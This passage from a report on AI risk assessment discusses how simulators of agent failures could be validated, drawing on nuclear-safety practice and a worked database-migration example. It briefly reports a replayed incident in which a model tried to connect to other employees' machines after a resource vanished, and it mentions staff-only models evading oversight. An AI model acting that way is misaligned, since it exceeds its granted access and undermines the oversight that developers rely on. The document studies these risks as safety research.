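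Agents also make many small mistakes that their developers can count, but few of these resemble a serious accident. An emergency stop differs from a crash mainly in the distance left between two cars, so the frequency of emergency stops is some evidence about the frequency of crashes, but asking for needless confirmation is not a mild form of deleting a database. The closest equivalent to an emergency stop is a deletion that an engineer reversed in time, and a company could record how many minutes remained before the last backup expired.

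## What an unvalidated simulator can support, and how one could be validated

Waymo can check its simulator against millions of miles of driving every week, but nobody can check a simulator of AI-caused catastrophes that way. Jackson and colleagues point out that modellers can only show that a risk model is valid by comparing it with the outcomes it is meant to help prevent.

The workshop participants left this unresolved and asked which standards of validation are achievable and still strict enough to justify using a model. Jackson and colleagues add that risk assessment aims to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, not to predict the future perfectly. How good a simulator has to be therefore depends on the decision it informs.

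### Whether anyone can validate a model

Modellers have disagreed about validation for decades. Writing about ecology, Rykiel (1996) noted that some authors called it essential and others impossible, while a third group argued that data can only show that a model is wrong.

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) make the best-known case that validation is impossible in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, with models of groundwater and nuclear waste sites in mind. They argue that people can prove a claim only about a closed system, one with no outside influences and no unknown inputs. A model of the natural world always leaves something out and relies on inputs that nobody has measured completely. Observations can therefore confirm a model, in the sense of making it more probable, but cannot prove it true, just as finding someone at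 home does not prove that it is raining, even if they promised to stay home when it rains.

Oreskes and colleagues also point out that different models can fit the same data, and that two errors can cancel without anyone noticing. In the migration example, the probability of permanent loss is $e^{-t/m}$, where $t$ is the deadline and $m$ the engineer's average delay. A deadline of 60 minutes and a delay of 10 give 0.0025, but so do 120 and 20. If the simulator used the first pair and the second were correct, a company could observe thousands of faulty migrations and find losses at the predicted rate, even though both inputs were wrong. The error would appear when the company changed something, such as the deadline. With an extra half hour, the simulator would predict a probability of 0.00012, but the real one would be 0.00055, about 4.5 times higher.

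Hydrologists often tune a model to one part of their data and test it on the rest. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the test usually fails and the modellers then tune the model to the test data too. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy", which is close to Lewis's complaint that reactor codes are "matured". They would drop the word "validated" and describe a model's fit as good, fair or poor.

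Oreskes and colleagues' logic is sound, but it applies to every empirical claim, so it cannot by itself distinguish RELAP5 from a newly written simulator. We can distinguish them by the amount and variety of evidence for each, and Oreskes and colleagues accept that more numerous and more varied confirmations make a model more likely to be sound.

Many models are also not meant to be true in every detail. In *Validating Idealized Models*, Weisberg argues that the classical theory of confirmation is a poor guide to such models because it explains how evidence supports the truth of a hypothesis. He begins to develop a separate theory of validation for them.

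Reactor reviewers avoid the question of whether a code is true in general by judging it for one use at a time. Siu recommends the same for dynamic PRA, and wants reviewers to examine the data that users enter for a particular plant as well as the general program. The US military has a formal process for judging a simulation by its use, called verification, validation and accreditation. Siu explains that the military recognises how hard it is to validate a simulation of war, and uses this phrase rather than just "validation" to stress that the simulation must be acceptable for its intended purpose.

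Accreditation requires someone to state what a simulator is for, though it adds no evidence about the simulator. A company might accredit its migration simulator for comparing backup policies but not for estimating how many databases it will lose each year.

### Several models instead of one

The participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop leaned towards building several models rather than searching for a single best one. Confidence in an estimate grows when models with different assumptions give similar results, and any disagreement between them shows which assumptions matter most. Jackson and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging weights each model by how likely it is to predict well. Siu suggests that a set of forecasts, like the different tracks that models predict for a hurricane, can be more useful for some decisions than one best estimate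 with an uncertainty range.

Weather forecasters can set those weights because they soon find out which model was right. For AI catastrophes the weights would be guesses, and the rule for combining the models could matter as much as the models themselves. Suppose three models estimate the yearly probability of some disaster at one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The average is about one in 3,000, because the highest estimate dominates it. The median is one in 100,000, more than thirty times lower. Jackson and colleagues list the choice of rule as an open problem.

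Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when the models have a common source. Few people understand both advanced AI and fields such as biological weapons, so some researchers use language models as simulated experts. Workshop participants were encouraged by studies in which the simulated experts' estimates correlated highly with those of human experts. But Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, since the estimators share an architecture with the systems whose risk they estimate. If ten simulated experts are built on one language model, their agreement may add little to a single estimate.

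If any of these figures are published, readers may also mistake them for measurements. Someone who reads "at least 1 in 10,000 a year" may well remember it as "1 in 10,000". Oreskes and colleagues worry about this when people use models to justify controversial public decisions, because the word "validated" implies truth.

A company that releases a system has decided that its risk is acceptable, with or without a number, so keeping the figures secret would not remove that judgement. A range rounded to powers of ten, published with a statement of what it is for, is harder to misread than a figure like 0.0025.

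### What each use requires

Jackson and colleagues argue that the quality of a risk model cannot be separated from its purpose. For the simulators in this report, the evidence needed rises roughly in this order:

| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Finding sequences that nobody had foreseen | None in advance, because engineers can check each sequence on the real system |
| Ranking safeguards | Tests of how the simulator responds to each safeguard |
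| Finding out which inputs matter | Tests of how it responds to each input, and a search for inputs that it lacks |
| Estimating how often a common failure occurs | Forecasts that match counts from real use |
| Showing that a risk is below a limit | Accurate probabilities for the sequences it contains, and an upper limit on the risk from those it lacks |

A badly wrong simulator can still turn up a sequence worth knowing about. If the script's log files fill the disk in a sandbox run and trigger the clean-up job, an engineer can check within minutes whether the same could happen on the real server, so a false lead wastes only those few minutes.

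Runs that find nothing are more misleading, because an important scenario may be too rare to come up or missing from the model. Siu describes a plant where operators shut down a reactor because they had lost contact with a diver inspecting the neighbouring unit's piping in a shared pump house. Few people would have included that in a simulator. The Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 US report that first used event trees on a large scale, included a quick analysis of fire only after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant that year. Siu suggests searching operating records for events that the model could not have produced.

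A simulator can rank safeguards correctly without accurate probabilities, for example when its error adds the same amount to every option, but an error that affects one option more than another can reverse the order. Suppose the company can either keep its backups for 90 minutes instead of 60, or buy a better paging system that cuts the engineer's average delay from 10 minutes to 7. The simulator gives a loss probability of 0.00012 for the longer backups and 0.00019 for the paging system, so it ranks the longer backups first. If the clean-up job actually deletes the last copy after 30 minutes, keeping backups longer changes nothing and the loss probability stays at 0.050, while the paging system reduces it to 0.014. Five simulators that all took the deadline from the backup settings would all rank the two options in the wrong order.

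Workshop participants suggested sensitivity analysis as a partial substitute for comparison with outcomes. If the result hardly changes when an input varies widely, an error in that input matters less. Analysts can also calculate Shapley values, which divide the variation in a result among the inputs, and check whether the inputs rank in the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking shows that the model is coherent, but not that it is correct.

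An input that the simulator ignores always appears unimportant. In the migration simulator, free disk space would have no effect on the result, so the company might not measure it, even though it determines when the last backup disappears.

Estimates of common failures are easier to check because real use soon produces cases to count. Deployment simulation checked its estimates this way for chat models, and they were typically off by a factor of 1.5 and at worst by a factor of 21. But a simulator's overall failure rate can match the real one by luck. If it overestimates how often scripts are faulty on new databases and underestimates it on old ones, the errors may cancel out until the company acquires a firm whose databases are mostly old. Comparing simulated and real rates for each kind of database would reveal the problem earlier.

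Showing that a risk is below a limit is the hardest use. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds, because they cover only a small part of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can show that a system exceeds a limit, but not that it stays within one. Suppose the company accepts one permanent loss per 1,000 faulty migrations. If the well-tested branches of its tree add up to 12.5 per 1,000, it must act, whatever the simulator leaves out. But if they add up to 0.006 per 1,000, whether the risk is within the limit depends almost entirely on the missing scenarios. Even concluding that the system exceeds the limit assumes that the simulator does not overstate the risk from the branches it contains, which can easily happen when scenarios are designed to provoke misbehaviour.

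Repairs also tend to make a risk look too low. After an accident, engineers add their fix to the simulator, the sequence disappears from the tree and the estimate falls. PRA specialists have long argued about how much credit a fix deserves. Siu suspects that simulations built from individual mechanisms make it more tempting to assume that a fix works perfectly.

### Evidence that a company could collect

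A company that wants to validate its migration simulator should first write down what the simulator is for, how accurate it must be for that purpose and which conditions it should cover. Tests then establish which of those conditions belong to the validated range. The control program can mark every branch that leaves this range and calculate how much of the risk comes from marked branches. In the earlier example, where night-time migrations accounted for most of the risk, it would report a probability of 0.016, with 86% of it from untested conditions.

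Tests of single mechanisms, such as the practice deletions suggested earlier, provide the evidence that is easiest to collect. If the alert fires in every one of 300 trials, it very probably fails in fewer than 1% of cases. Engineers can also fill the disk of a copied system and record when the last backup disappears, which would reveal the clean-up job.

Jackson and colleagues call checks of this kind partial validation. For misuse of AI, they suggest using studies that developers and evaluators already run, in which novice hackers attempt a challenge with unrestricted access to an AI model. Modellers would compare their estimate with the result before adding it to the risk model, because they can't test the model against data it already includes.

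Testing the engineer's response requires unannounced drills with real staff at all hours. Some should run the whole accident on a copy of the company's systems, from the faulty script to the restored data, because separate tests do not show how the parts affect one another. Drills are expensive, so there will be few. If 30 drills give an average delay of 10 minutes, the standard error is about 1.8 minutes. With a deadline of 60 minutes, the loss probability is 0.0007 if the true average is one standard error lower, at 8.2 minutes, and 0.006, about nine times as high, if it is one standard error higher, at 11.8 minutes.

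It also helps to record what people believed during a drill. In 1985, operators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant lost the normal supply of water to the steam generators and did not start the emergency cooling that their procedures called for. According to Siu, they were reluctant to contaminate the containment and thought they could restore the water in time, which they did. Anyone who built a crew model from a record containing only "procedure not followed" would have drawn the wrong conclusion about why the operators acted as they did.

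Before releasing each new agent, the company can register forecasts of everything it can count afterwards, including near misses. If the engineer's average delay is 10 minutes, about 5% of alerts should go unnoticed for more than half an hour. In 1,000 real alerts that means about 50, give or take 7. If 100 do, the simulator is wrong about slow responses. The company would discover this from delays that mostly did no harm, since the simulator predicts only two or three of more than an hour.

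An outside organisation should hold the real counts until the forecasts are fixed, so that nobody has to take the company's word that it hadn't seen them. Jackson and colleagues' participants added that an organisation should not audit developers it also sells services to.

Another check is to replay past accidents. OpenAI reran a small number of cases from internal use, in which a model had pursued misaligned actions, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of those, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began connecting to other machines, including some that belonged to other employees, which it failed to get into.

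Replays like this test the safeguards. To test the simulator as well, a company would first rerun each accident many times with the old safeguards and see whether it happens again. A single run without the accident proves little, since the original may have been bad luck. Three hundred runs without it would suggest either that the accident had less than a 1% chance of happening or that the simulator lacks something that caused it. The company should also withhold some accident records from the people who build the simulator, who might otherwise adjust it until it reproduces every accident.

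Each new version of the AI model requires repeating some of this work, wherever the new agent does things that no test covered. Jackson and colleagues recommend a register of the assumptions behind every number in a risk model, with the evidence for each, so that the model's maintainers can see what a new event overturns. Participants generally thought that such events should prompt updates, not just a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule can be too slow when AI is changing quickly and can waste effort when nothing important has changed.

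### Validation with very little data

Reactor engineers also have to estimate the probability of failures that have rarely happened. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describe how a group at the University of Illinois does this for two emergency diesel generators that can fail for the same reason. Analysts usually use industry records to get the fraction of failures in which both generators fail, which is 0.0138 in this case. These records are sparse and may not fit a particular plant.

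The Illinois group simulated one cause of generator failure, a brass coupling in the oil system that cracks under vibration. One part of the simulator calculates how the crack grows, and another represents inspections and repairs, including bad repairs that leave the coupling misaligned. The two parts exchange results every 12 simulated hours for 40 simulated years. For this cause, the estimated fraction of failures that affect both generators was about 0.0023, a sixth of the industry value. The chance of a bad repair contributed most to the uncertainty, much more than the physics of the crack.

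Since there are hardly any data to compare this with, the group uses a procedure called probabilistic validation:

1. The modellers write down several candidate forms of the simulator instead of choosing one.
2. They combine the candidates in a Bayesian belief network, which represents how uncertain quantities depend on one another.
3. They run randomly drawn inputs through the candidates.
4. From the results they construct a probability box, a pair of curves that mark the lowest and highest probabilities consistent with what they know.
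5. They compare the box with acceptance criteria that they set beforehand.

In the migration example, the engineer's delay could be a single random wait or the sum of five independent stages. As calculated earlier, the probability that she needs more than an hour is 0.0025 for the single wait and about 0.000000004 for the five stages. A box that allowed for both would cover the whole range between them. If the company required a probability below 0.001, it would have to reject the simulator for that purpose, even though the five-stage model easily meets the requirement. An analyst who had considered only the five stages would have accepted it.

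The procedure shows disagreement between known alternatives, but a box cannot account for a possibility that no candidate includes, such as the clean-up job. Bui and colleagues do not report how well the estimate for the generators met the criteria. An article with the details was still under review in July 2026.

They also limit how much the simulator can change the final figure. Of 52 recorded generator failures, only one involved the simulated part, so they give the simulated value a weight of one in 52:

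$$\alpha=\frac{1\times0.0023+51\times0.0138}{52}\approx0.0136$$

The simulation therefore lowers the industry value by 1.6%, although the simulated result is one-sixth of that value. If the coupling represented a wider group of parts that accounted for three of the 52 failures, the reduction would be 4.8%. A company with a few dozen recorded deletions could use the same rule, replacing past experience with simulator results only for the kinds of failure the simulator covers. For catastrophes that have never happened, there are no past failures from which to set the weights.

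### What the EU and OpenAI ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers who have signed it to model and estimate systemic risks, but only for the most advanced models. Jackson and colleagues report that the Code requires "state of the art" methods without defining the term, and that experts do not agree on what the state of the art is. The wording leaves open how well validated a simulator must be before a developer can base an estimate on it.

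California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. A risk is catastrophic under the law if it could plausibly contribute to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition doesn't specify how unlikely developers have to make such an event.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules. The framework covers released models and some that only staff use. For the staff-only models, the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

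OpenAI has since adopted the idea of a safety case, which the UN's new driving rules also call for. A safety case has to show that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and considers them hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unplanned complexity.

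*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how the safety case for a training run is reviewed. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the case and assesses the risk separately, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate it, the company must be ready to pause all the affected runs. The account mentions no numerical limit on risk.

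Jackson and colleagues do not expect a safety case to produce a probability, but they think it can cite one from a risk model as evidence. OpenAI's procedure would give such a figure some useful scrutiny, and the rule about pausing works like the register of assumptions. But if the writer of the dissenting report uses the training team's simulator, both assessments will contain the same errors.

OpenAI's later document *Managing frontier AI risk* arranges the company's safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes. When staff begin to use a model, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, and after public release it guards against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. OpenAI could also use the staff stage to validate a simulator, by comparing the simulator's forecasts with the model's real behaviour before customers have access. A good match would be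 weaker evidence about how the model behaves with customers, who give it different tasks.
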